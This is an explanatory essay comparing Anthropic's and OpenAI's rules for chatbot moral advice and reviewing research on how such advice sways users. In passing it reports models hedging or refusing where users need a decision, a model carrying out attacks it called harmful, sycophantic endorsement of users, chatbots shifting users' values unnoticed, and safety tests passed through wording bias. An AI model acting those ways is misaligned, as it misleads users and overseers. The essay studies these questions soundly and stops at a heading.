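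Anthropic and OpenAI rank refusal and hedging in nearly opposite ways. Anthropic considers an open refusal honest, because the user knows they haven't received an answer, and a deliberately vague reply worse, because it looks like an answer. OpenAI objects more to refusal, because it considers avoiding a polarising subject a form of agenda, and it approves of a balanced survey of views.

The two companies come much closer on politics. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people from every side and keeps quiet about personal opinions at work. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its views on hot-button issues. If asked directly, it can decline to share its view while admitting that it has one. Anthropic means this reticence mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values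 differ or the evidence is unclear, such as the ethics of abortion. It doesn't want Claude to pretend that a question has two sides when the evidence is clear.

### "Should I report her?" under each document

The timesheet case falls between the examples in both documents. It isn't a public controversy, and it isn't a case where everyone agrees.

A model that followed the October 2025 Model Spec closely would probably help the user think without giving a verdict. It might explain what a report could mean for the colleague and for the people covering her hours, ask whether the user has spoken to her, and end by saying that the decision is the user's. The rule on moral questions and the break-up example both support this reading. The model could go somewhat further, because OpenAI also wants the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" willing to challenge the user. If the user had already decided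 to say nothing because "everyone does it", the assistant could object.

A model that followed the constitution closely would be more likely to give its view. It might recommend talking to the colleague first and reporting her only if she carried on, give its reasons, and add that it was unsure how much her father's illness should count. Anthropic asks for reticence on hot-button issues, and a padded timesheet isn't one. The model could also decline to give a view, but it would have to say so.

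The difference is in the models' default replies, and users can remove most of it by asking differently. Either model should give a verdict if the user says, "Give me your honest opinion in one sentence." For the question "Should euthanasia be legal?", the two documents would lead to almost the same reply even without such a request.

Both approaches have drawbacks. The first makes the advice less useful to someone who wanted an opinion, and it can hide a leaning, as when gpt-3.5-turbo listed more libertarian arguments than authoritarian ones. The second lets one company's model influence a great many private decisions. If the model is also biased towards answering "no", frank answers will pass that bias on to users more directly.

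### Do the models do what the documents ask?

By OpenAI's own account, its models follow its Model Spec only partly. The company tries to write the document for behaviour it expects to reach within about three months, so it is usually a little ahead of the models. OpenAI added in a March 2026 post that training can accidentally teach something that conflicts with the document, that it can't cover every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. This last problem could include a model that learns to avoid taking sides in politics and then avoids taking sides on everything.

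Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
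| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally do better, and Guo and Wolfe attribute some of the improvement to OpenAI having changed the document since it trained the older ones. GPT-4o was therefore tested on some rules that didn't exist when it was trained. The model used as the judge also scored highest. A model could plausibly interpret the rules in the same way it follows them, which would raise its own score, though the result may be a coincidence.

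The scores provide little information about moral questions in particular. Neutrality on ethics is a tiny part of the test, which also covers tone, formatting and whether a bot restricted to haiku writes only haiku. The test averages fewer than three conversations per requirement, so even a separate score for moral neutrality would be very rough. Guo and Wolfe describe the test as a low-resolution view and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

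Outsiders have even less evidence. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* divides the evidence into observations of models' behavior and information about developers' processes, and finds significant gaps in what is available. Researchers can test models' behavior themselves, but most of the moral experiments so far weren't designed to check whether models follow their specs. They usually required a choice, and a model that chooses when told to isn't violating a default that users can override.

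A behaviour can appear in a developer's rules and be nearly absent from its model. An example in OpenAI's rules has the assistant flip an imaginary coin when a user forces it to take a side. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the researchers explicitly allowed GPT-4o to flip a coin, but it hardly ever did. The comparison is imperfect because the kidney question is much graver than the unnamed debate in OpenAI's example, and OpenAI may not have trained GPT-4o on that example at all.

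Developers also use ordinary product updates to adjust how much their models hedge, without changing their published principles. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant was meant to give people seeking advice clearer answers and put the most important information first. An update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March was meant to cut unnecessary caveats, dead ends and "overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI was evidently trying to make the model both less evasive and less blunt. The notes give no figures for moral questions, so a user who found ChatGPT more forthcoming about the timesheet that spring couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed its policy on moral advice or only the model's writing style.

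A developer could settle much of this by training two copies of a model that differ only in their rule on moral questions, and giving both the same dilemmas in several wordings. If the copy allowed to take sides hedged less but still answered "no" to both a question and its opposite, the hedging would come from the written rule and the contradictions from something else in the training. No developer appears to have published such an experiment.

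## How does the advice affect the people who ask for it?

Moral advice from a chatbot can change what people think about a hypothetical dilemma, often about as much as the same advice from a person. It's less clear whether the advice changes what they do. OpenAI defends neutrality partly because it worries about influencing users, but hardly anyone has tested whether a balanced answer influences people less than a firm one.

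### Six answers from ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested ChatGPT's advice on the trolley dilemma. On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several versions of one question, such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?", each in a new conversation. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind. They don't report how many answers they collected, so the result shows that ChatGPT could contradict itself, but not how often or whether the wording or random sampling was responsible.

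A week later, the researchers showed these answers to people online. Each person read either the switch or the footbridge dilemma with a screenshot of one answer, attributed either to ChatGPT, described as "an AI-powered chatbot", or to a moral adviser. The 24 conditions combined two dilemmas, two sources, two directions of advice and three versions of each. Participants then judged whether the sacrifice was right.

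Participants' judgments followed the advice in both dilemmas, and on the footbridge the advice reversed the majority view. A follow-up by the same researchers, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives the footbridge figures. After ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, 63% approved of pushing the man, compared with 25% after it argued against. When the same answers came from the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%.

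Krügel and colleagues conclude that knowing the advice came from a chatbot did almost nothing to protect people from its influence. This is clearly true in the switch case but less clear in the footbridge case, where the gap was 38 percentage points for ChatGPT and 55 for the adviser. The difference between those gaps narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Naming ChatGPT may have reduced the advice's effect there, but most of the effect remained.

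When asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% of people said yes. Taken alone, that figure could be about right. If 44% of people would have approved of the push without advice, halfway between 63% and 25%, then ChatGPT's advice changed only 19% of judgments in either direction.

The better evidence is what people said they would have thought without the advice. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups' views without it should have been roughly the same. But people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have favoured it anyway. They had apparently adopted the advice as their own opinion without noticing. They were less likely to believe that others would have reached the same view unaided, and only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same without advice.

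### The missing 59%

The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only 767. At the end of the survey, they asked each participant two questions, who had given the advice and which side it took, and dropped the 59% who got either one wrong.

They had registered this rule before collecting the data, so they didn't choose it to improve the results. But people took the memory test after giving their verdict, and the verdict could have affected their memory. Someone who read an argument for the push and rejected it might wrongly remember the advice as agreeing with them, and so be excluded from the analysis. Excluding such people would make the advice look more persuasive than it was.

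Even without this problem, the results describe only people who took in the advice. If the advice had no effect on the other 59%, the 38-point gap would be about 16 points across all participants (0.41 × 38). People who ask a chatbot about their own lives probably read the reply more closely than people earning $1.25 for a survey. They also know more about their own situation and may already have strong feelings about it, which could make them harder to sway.

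### A second test, in Japan

Krügel and colleagues gave everyone advice, so they couldn't tell whether the arguments for the sacrifice, the arguments against it, or both had changed people's minds. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a group that received none, in two studies with 1,925 people in Japan. Of the 111 people in that group, 50.5% approved of the switch and 22.5% of the push. Ikeda had GPT-4 argue for each side, chose arguments that eight students had found about equally persuasive, and showed them to the other 1,814 people, attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. Some of these people faced other decisions instead of the switch or the push, such as choosing a surgeon.

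The advice shifted judgments of the switch dilemma in both directions, whichever source people saw. It had no detectable effect on judgments of the footbridge dilemma. Ikeda writes that this was visible only because one group received no advice, but a gap as large as the one in the earlier experiment would have shown up without that group, so the two experiments' footbridge results conflict.

Ikeda suggests that logical arguments don't shift judgments that rest on strong negative feelings. The disagreement could also come from the studies' different countries and arguments, or from the earlier study's exclusion of people who had forgotten the advice, which Ikeda doesn't report doing. A more recent experiment, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), doesn't support the emotional explanation. More than 30% of its participants completely reversed a trolley judgment after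 reading a model's counterargument. The researchers had expected more reversals on the switch than on the footbridge, but the results didn't show this. Some of these people might have changed their answer anyway, as 8–20% did in earlier research that simply asked the same question twice.

Ikeda also found that people who find decisions difficult and often reconsider them were more likely to be swayed by ChatGPT. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of this tendency raised the odds by about 35%. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. However, Ikeda counted people as swayed if their answer differed from the one they said they would have given without advice. If people are as bad at judging what they would have answered as Krügel and colleagues found, the scale may partly measure who admits to being swayed.

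### Do the reasons do the persuading?

Krügel and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment in May 2023. Half of the participants read advice with an argument, and half read only the recommendation. As before, the researchers varied the direction of the advice and its supposed source, and analysed only the 1,269 people who remembered both.

Advice given without an argument influenced people as much as advice given with one. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* attributes this to people following the advice first and rationalising it afterwards. If so, explaining a verdict does little to help users judge it for themselves, which weakens one argument for franker models.

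But the experiment may have been a poor test of whether reasons matter. Krügel and colleagues had described ChatGPT's original arguments as well phrased but not particularly deep, and anyone facing a trolley problem can already see that one option saves more people. In the timesheet case, a chatbot might point out that someone else could get the blame for the missing hours, which would give the user something new to consider.

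Which choice the advice recommends seems to matter more than the argument for it. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff tested advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone for a greater good. Duty-based advice reliably led to more duty-based choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a person. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found that people moved towards an AI's advice especially when it was duty-based. In these dilemmas, duty-based advice usually means advising people not to act. GPT-4-class models lean towards inaction, so their typical advice may be the kind people follow most readily.

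### GPT-4 against "The Ethicist"

People also rate this advice highly. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), a study from the Wharton School, compared GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times's advice column "The Ethicist". It used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's training. In one, a man has hidden from his spouse of ten years that a trust fund pays him $25,000 a month. GPT-4 advised him to tell the truth and called the conversation "inevitable".

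Some raters scored the usefulness of one piece of advice at a time, from 1 to 7. Others saw both pieces and chose the more useful one. The raters were not told who had written each piece.

| Raters | Average score: Appiah | Average score: GPT-4 | Chose GPT-4's advice when shown both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

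Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. The raters were imagining themselves in someone else's position, so the scores don't show whether the advice would have helped the person who wrote in. Terwiesch and Meincke also point out that an average score penalises controversial advice, and that GPT-4's training may have made it agreeable.

In 2025, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, reported a slightly better result for GPT-4o, whose advice Americans rated as a little more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance. Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, a problem the Wharton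 researchers had avoided.

### Who people think wrote it

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the Wharton team (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) later tested how much the adviser's identity matters, using the same 20 dilemmas and 642 people in three groups. People who saw only the dilemma would have chosen an AI adviser over a human expert 27.4% of the time. The other two groups read advice from both. Those told who wrote each piece preferred the AI's advice 46.8% of the time, and those not told preferred it 53.7% of the time.

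The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the second said which advice was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question, so telling people who wrote the advice reduced the share who found the AI's more useful by about seven percentage points.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked 230 people to guess whether a person or one of two GPT-3.5 models had written short justifications of moral and non-moral choices, and to say whether they agreed with them. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer. In emotionally difficult dilemmas such as the footbridge, they agreed with the models' justifications more than with people's. But they generally agreed less with anything they believed an AI had written, whether or not it had.

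Garcia and colleagues interpret this as bias against AI. The causation could also be reversed, because someone who finds an answer cold or wrong may decide that a machine wrote it. Only an experiment that assigns the label at random can rule this out. Meincke and colleagues ran one and found a seven-point effect, which suggests that the bias is real but modest.

People who distrust AI advice may still be influenced by it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies, with more than 2,600 participants, in which people trusted an AI adviser less than a person who gave the same advice. In the 12-country study, people also trusted AI advisers less, but they still adjusted their judgments towards the AI's advice.

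### Real money and a live conversation

In most of these experiments, people read fixed advice about an imaginary case. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied conversations about a real decision in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others didn't discuss it with anyone.

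People rated ChatGPT's advice as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advice. The researchers had told everyone which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed it. The ratings still favoured ChatGPT when the researchers counted only those who believed it. The human advisers were ordinary participants who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525, so they were easier to beat than a professional columnist. ChatGPT's advice was also more definite. It suggested a sum in 63.9% of conversations, compared with 33.3% for the human advisers.

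Even so, ChatGPT had no clear effect on donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be chance. But the evidence that ChatGPT had no effect at all is weak, and a difference of a few pounds could easily have gone undetected.

The content of the advice may explain the result. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversation, the sums it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. It never openly challenged anyone, and in 87% of conversations it endorsed what the user was doing, much as other models told both people in a quarrel that they were right.

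An experiment that assigns advice at random measures how much a chatbot can influence people. In an ordinary conversation, the user's own view affects the advice, so the chatbot may confirm a decision more often than it changes one. Tests that ask a model for its verdict in isolation may also misrepresent the advice users get, because the model that gave the 20 identical answers gave quite different ones in conversation with users.

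### A firm verdict or a balanced answer?

Krügel and colleagues proposed that chatbots decline to take a moral stance and ideally give the arguments on both sides, though they doubted that a chatbot would always recognise a dilemma. They didn't test the proposal, since all six answers in their study took a side. The Wharton researchers told GPT-4 to write as an ethics columnist, so their ratings don't apply to its usual disclaimers. Before anyone rated the answers, Garcia and colleagues removed replies such as "it depends" and those that argued both sides without choosing.

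The case for hedging depends partly on how a balanced answer, compared with a firm verdict, affects people's trust, their judgment and the quality of their reasoning. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving people a moral dilemma and randomly assigning them one or the other.

The closest substitute for a direct study is *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 83 people discussed a social issue with a chatbot before discussing it with another person. One chatbot stayed balanced, one always opposed the user, and one always agreed. People trusted the balanced chatbot more than the opposing one (5.49 against 4.56), but the opposing one changed more opinions.

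This fits OpenAI's early worry that a cautious tone could make a model seem trustworthy, and it suggests that neutrality might reduce influence without reducing trust. But the opposing chatbot contradicted every user, whereas an adviser with a firm view would agree with some and disagree with others, so the experiment can't separate the effects of firmness and disagreement. The groups were also small, and the topic was a social issue rather than a personal decision.

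People may sometimes want to be told what to do. In four of the 20 "Ethicist" dilemmas, Meincke and colleagues found that people who had read both pieces of advice preferred the AI less often than people who had read neither. In those cases, Appiah gave clear directions and GPT-4 was more abstract. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and the four dilemmas were also less emotional than most, so the directness of the advice may not be the reason.

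In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that always argued from duties and one from outcomes. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Afterwards, each group leaned further towards its chatbot's outlook. The groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in duty-based thinking and about 1.0 in outcome-based thinking. Two weeks later, these differences had narrowed to 0.5 and 0.7.

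In a second study, with 274 Americans, those who talked to the duty-based chatbot became more duty-based in their thinking, which predicted less support for 10 of 11 proposed policies. These included both abortion rights and gun restrictions, so the shift was away from change in general rather than towards one political side. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to omission bias, which would mean that a chatbot can pass this bias on to its users. However, the link between people's thinking and their policy views is a statistical association, which is weaker evidence than the first study's comparison of randomly assigned groups.

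In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change how they rated the scenarios, and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot moved the ratings in the intended direction, and the change was larger two weeks later. The control chatbot had no such effect. Participants did not realise the first chatbot was meant to persuade them.

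Both studies show that one-sided advice can have lasting effects, but neither shows that an answer presenting both sides would have less influence. Lyu and colleagues' control group used no AI. In the other study, the control chatbot didn't change ratings, so merely discussing a scenario with a chatbot doesn't seem to shift them, but a chatbot that presents the arguments for each side still might. An answer that presents both sides can also favor one, as gpt-3.5-turbo's did on social questions, and users might find that harder to notice than an open recommendation.

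Even less is known about whether either kind of answer helps people reason. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) includes interviews with people who had seen an AI's answers to moral questions. One participant agreed the AI knew more about morality than they did. Another got the opposite answer from the AI, reread the question and decided their own answer was more moral. A firm verdict can evidently lead people to defer to the AI or to reconsider the question, but there are too few interviews to tell which is more common.

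## Is this behaviour a safety concern or reasonable caution?

Critics of these answers mostly object to inconsistency and the lean towards inaction, while defenders mostly defend hedging, indecision and some refusals, so both can be right about the same model. They disagree most directly about what a model should say when someone needs a decision and the facts don't settle what to do.

### The case for concern

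Critics worry that a model's answer to a moral question doesn't predict its next answer or its conduct. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, suggests that one reason is that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable standpoint. The worry about answers is somewhat overstated. Huang recovered similar stances from ratings, yes-or-no answers and free text, so a model's answers do predict one another if researchers ask in enough ways. The worry about conduct is better founded, because Mythos 5 went ahead with attacks that it called harmful when researchers asked about them.

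A model can also pass a safety test for irrelevant reasons if the test asks each question in only one form. Oh and Demberg reversed nearly all of Llama 2's apparent preferences by changing the labels on the options. Suppose a developer asks whether an AI agent may switch off a safety monitor to finish a job, and counts "no" as a pass. A model that has no view on this but leans strongly towards the word "no" (a bias of −0.9 in Huang's notation) passes 95% of the time. The same model fails 95% of the time if the developer instead asks whether the agent should leave the monitor running.

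Safety questions are usually clear-cut, and a firm stance on them leaves little room for bias. But the test is meant to find models that lack a firm stance, and a convenient wording lets those models pass.

Inconsistent models may also give users arbitrary advice. In an essay for FASPE, a fellowship programme in professional ethics, a group of fellows asks whether models' inconsistencies might "subtly shift user attitudes over time". Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's contradictory advice moved people's judgments in both directions.

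If a model's answer depends on whether you ask about reporting your colleague or about keeping quiet, you can't allow for that, because you don't know your wording mattered. This makes it more of a safety concern than conflicting advice from friends, since you usually know something about a friend and can allow for it.

The last complaint is that a habit of recommending inaction is itself a moral position. The FASPE fellows argue that no tool is ethically neutral, and the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues measured is a good example. A defender could answer that recommending inaction is often sensible for an adviser who knows little about the case, because you can still report a colleague next week but can't take back a report. This justifies advising someone to wait when waiting does little harm, but not as a general habit, because an engineer who has found a crack in a bridge can't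 safely wait.

### Consistent and still wrong

Making models consistent would solve only part of the problem. An adviser could recommend protecting a colleague every time, whether the question is about reporting or staying silent, whether it is put in words or letters, and whichever option comes first. It would get a perfect score on any test that only rewords the question, but it would also tell a nurse to keep quiet about a colleague who steals patients' morphine.

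A model still has to be consistent to avoid errors. When questions have a right answer, a model that contradicts itself on 30% of pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions gets at least 15% of all its answers wrong, because one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong. But a model that never contradicts itself could have any error rate from 0% to 100%. When neither option is better, a model that recommends first one and then the other as better is wrong both times.

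The consistent adviser lacks sensitivity to the facts that matter. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, made this distinction between moral performance and moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations.

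To test competence, researchers would vary the facts as well as the wording. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if you're planning a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when the party is mentioned. It shouldn't change its verdict because you lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. The questions also need to be new, because models' training data includes the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. One example in the *Nature* paper is a case of artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Since moral norms vary between cultures, Haas and colleagues also suggest that the field may need an international effort to develop culturally specific tests.

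A model could give good advice without being competent. Haas and colleagues argue that competence still matters because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, including in cases nobody has tested. A long and varied enough record of good advice could also provide that evidence, but no such record exists yet for organ allocation or advice to millions of people.

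Researchers don't all mean the same thing by competence. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define it in *Discerning What Matters* as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. By that definition, a model that says one thing and does another fails in competence as well as honesty. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not adequately test the moral reasoning that models need in practice. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the *Nature* paper, doubts that current models are competent but thinks future ones might be. This is an informed opinion, since he also says that researchers don't yet have the tests to settle the matter.

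### Choices with no better option

Defenders of caution point out that some dilemmas may have no option that is better than the others for a model to recommend. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues that the options in a typical hard choice are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Chang uses dessert to illustrate how two options can be unequal even though neither is better. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Someone then adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but you still don't find it better than the sorbet. If the two had been equally tasty at the start, the pie with cream would now taste better than the sorbet, so they can't have been equal.

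The same test works for the timesheet case. Suppose you think neither reporting your colleague nor keeping quiet is better. You then learn that the company would let her repay the money in instalments, which makes reporting slightly less harsh. If you still can't call reporting better, the options weren't equal, and a model's answer that they were equal would have been wrong.

One option may be better even if you don't know which. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes this as a minority view. Chang replies that you can hardly be ignorant of which dessert tastes better to you. Her reply is less convincing for moral questions, because nobody is an authority on what a colleague deserves in the way they are on their own tastes. For such cases, she argues that you need only "practical certainty", meaning enough confidence for what is at stake, and that you can sometimes be practically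 certain that neither option is better.

Practical certainty also helps to explain when an adviser should suspend judgment, saying only that they can't tell which option is better. Chang points out that you need much more confidence about whether you left a baby in a parked car than about whether you left the kitchen lights on. Similarly, a model could reasonably offer a view on whether to lend a friend £50 but withhold one on whether to end a parent's life support, even if its confidence was the same in both cases.

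Chang calls values with no common unit incommensurable, and argues that you can often still rank options that involve them. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life. (Wang uses "incommensurable" differently, for any two options where neither is better and they aren't equal.) So a model that offers only the familiar hedge that honesty and compassion "can't be measured on the same scale" hasn't yet given a reason for withholding a verdict.

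Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, the person choosing can still settle the matter by committing to one. In her example, reported in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, you make Harry the best person to spend your life with by committing to him. A machine could predict that commitment but couldn't make it for you, which is a good reason to leave decisions about careers and marriages to the user. This reason applies less well to the timesheet case, because your commitment to honesty doesn't obviously make it right to cost someone else her job.

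### One adviser for millions of people

A chatbot can give bad advice to far more people than a newspaper columnist can, and the worry is that one model's verdicts could gradually narrow the range of moral views in a society. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) cites an early 2024 experiment in which political conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The models were told to include their own thoughts but were not asked to persuade anyone.

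In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, chatbots shifted people's moral outlook for at least two weeks. One might expect a smaller effect on moral views because, as Lyu and colleagues note, people tend to distrust advice from algorithms, perhaps especially on moral questions, and reasoned argument without emotion often fails to change moral positions. These experiments measured changes in individuals, so they don't show that a whole society's views would converge.

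Even if the danger is real, avoiding all influence would be a poor solution. Stray argues that a model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments or even lie, because good arguments sometimes should change people's minds. On this view, what matters most is whether the model persuades people fairly.

Hedging doesn't remove the developer's influence either, because a model that presents two sides of a question still relies on somebody's decision that the question has two sides. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public documents, uses the term "moral compression" for the way developers reduce a wide range of moral disagreement to a short list of principles, labels or scores. The developer decides early on which disagreements a model may express and which count as faults to train away.

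### Verdicts without understanding

Many philosophers would find it odd to report a colleague only because a chatbot said that doing so was right, though they wouldn't object to trusting a doctor about a drug. Sarah McGrath discussed this contrast in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009).

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several explanations of what might be wrong with relying on moral testimony. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Relying on testimony may damage your character. Or you may have a reason to develop and use your own moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right as well as knowing that it is. For example, someone who knows that they should report a colleague, but not why, may not know whether to report the next one.

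Other philosophers accept part of this argument but not its conclusion. In the blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), Richard Chappell grants that testimony gives you knowledge at best, but argues that relying on it can be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable advice wouldn't improve your understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that understanding can pass from one person to another when the two cooperate and the listener doesn't simply defer. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, agrees that something is wrong with moral deference, but rejects the explanation based on understanding, along with those based on emotion, virtue and autonomy.

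For chatbots, the argument supports explaining a verdict more than withholding one, because a refusal gives the user no understanding. But giving reasons doesn't guarantee understanding. In Krügel and colleagues' follow-up experiment, advice swayed people just as much without reasons as with them.

### How sure should an unreliable adviser sound?

An adviser that often contradicts itself shouldn't sound certain. May is similarly cautious about claims that chatbots have moral expertise. According to UAB Reporter, he and his co-authors "wanted to pump the brakes" because researchers have no tests for the ability those claims depend on.

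If a model hedges on everything, its caveats don't help users tell which answers to doubt. For example, it might add the same caveats when answering a question about torture and a question about a timesheet.

It is also a warning sign if a model never finds a moral choice hard. Wang imagines Sartre's student choosing between staying with his mother and joining the war without any difficulty. We would suspect that something was wrong with him and hesitate to trust him with other serious decisions. The same suspicion is reasonable about such a model, although it could learn to describe a choice as agonising without changing how it chooses.

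### The trilemma

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, puts the case for caution in logical form. The inspiration is the CAP theorem in computer science. When a network failure separates the machines that store a database, the database must either refuse some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers. The counterpart for language models is an underdetermined question, in which the facts given are compatible with more than one answer. According to the trilemma, no reply to such a question can have all three of these properties:

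- It is correct, in the strong sense that it follows from the facts given.
- It is unbiased, in that it doesn't favour one answer unless the facts justify it.
- It is decisive, in that it picks one of the answers.

The proof takes only a few steps. Suppose the facts $F$ allow two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and don't justify preferring either. A decisive reply must pick one of them, and an unbiased reply can't. Neither answer follows from $F$, so a decisive reply isn't correct in the strong sense either. The model can make an answer follow only by adding a criterion $\theta$:

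$$F\cup\{\theta\}\models a_1$$

If the user didn't supply $\theta$ and nothing else justifies it, the model has added a preference of its own.

In Venugopal's main example, a user asks whether a scholarship should go to student A, who has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, or student B, who has 8.7 and severe need. A weighted average of merit and need can favour either student. Suppose you divide grades by 10 and count moderate need as 0.5 and severe need as 1. Student A then wins only if merit carries more than 86% of the weight. If you instead give each student 1 for the quality in which they lead and 0 for the other, A wins with anything above 50%. The choice of scale can therefore matter as much as the weights, and you can't check a model's answer if its only explanation is that it "balanced merit and need".

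The argument describes a dilemma rather than a trilemma. Under these definitions, a decisive reply to an underdetermined question is both incorrect and biased, so a model can be either decisive or both correct and unbiased.

The definition of correctness also assumes much of what defenders of caution need to prove. For a factual question, such as the capital of France, Venugopal lets the model use outside knowledge. If it may use outside moral knowledge too, many moral questions are no longer underdetermined. For example, the model doesn't need to be told that cruelty is wrong to answer someone who asks whether to drown a neighbour's noisy dog. A developer therefore can't use the trilemma to work out which moral questions are open.

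The trilemma works well on another of Venugopal's examples, "Should a company prioritize profit or employee well-being?" The possible answers are profit, well-being and a balance of the two, but the question doesn't specify how much each matters. A one-word answer would rely on the model's own judgment of their importance, and so would "Both matter equally." A conditional answer has very little downside for this user, since nobody has to act on such a general question.

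If fumes in the paint shop are making staff ill and the repair would cost 1% of this year's profit, leaving the fault alone makes sense only if you give the workers' health almost no weight. But the user still hasn't said how much weight to give health or profit. On a strict reading, the question is therefore as underdetermined as before, and a refusal would still count as correct and unbiased, even though most people would call it absurd.

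### When refusing has a cost

Suppose a hospital asks a model which of two patients should get a donated kidney that will soon be unusable. If the model refuses and nobody else decides in time, neither patient gets it. Venugopal counts a refusal as unbiased because it doesn't state a preference for either patient, but a refusal still favours whatever happens by default. In the timesheet case, if you have to approve your colleague's hours by five o'clock and get no advice, you will probably sign. A policy of refusing can therefore have much the same effect as omission bias.

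Indecision can be better than refusal when a model is asked which patient should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* argues that indecision can be a meaningful outcome of a moral decision. A coin flip treats the patients as having equal claims, which some people would reject, but it at least gives the kidney to someone.

Venugopal proposes a policy that allows for such cases with four possible responses. A model should answer directly if only one answer fits, ask for clarification if the user has given no criterion, give conditional answers if several criteria are plausible, and recommend an option with stated assumptions if the user needs a decision. The last three all apply to the kidney question, which has no stated criterion, several plausible ones and an urgent need for a decision, so the developer still has to say which response takes priority. The recommendation should surely take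 priority when people will die if the decision is delayed.

Hospitals can avoid some of these emergencies by settling the trade-offs in advance. Wang describes a study in which researchers used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers. They compared total deaths, differences in access between regions, and how far the organs had to travel. They could then eliminate any rule that did worse than another on some measures and no better on the others. Policymakers had to choose among the remaining rules, and they had time to argue about it. Once they had chosen, the rule could rank patients as soon as an organ arrived.

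### What a better answer could look like

Researchers and developers have proposed several ways to be useful without pretending to be sure. These invented replies show how each could work when a user asks whether to report a colleague:

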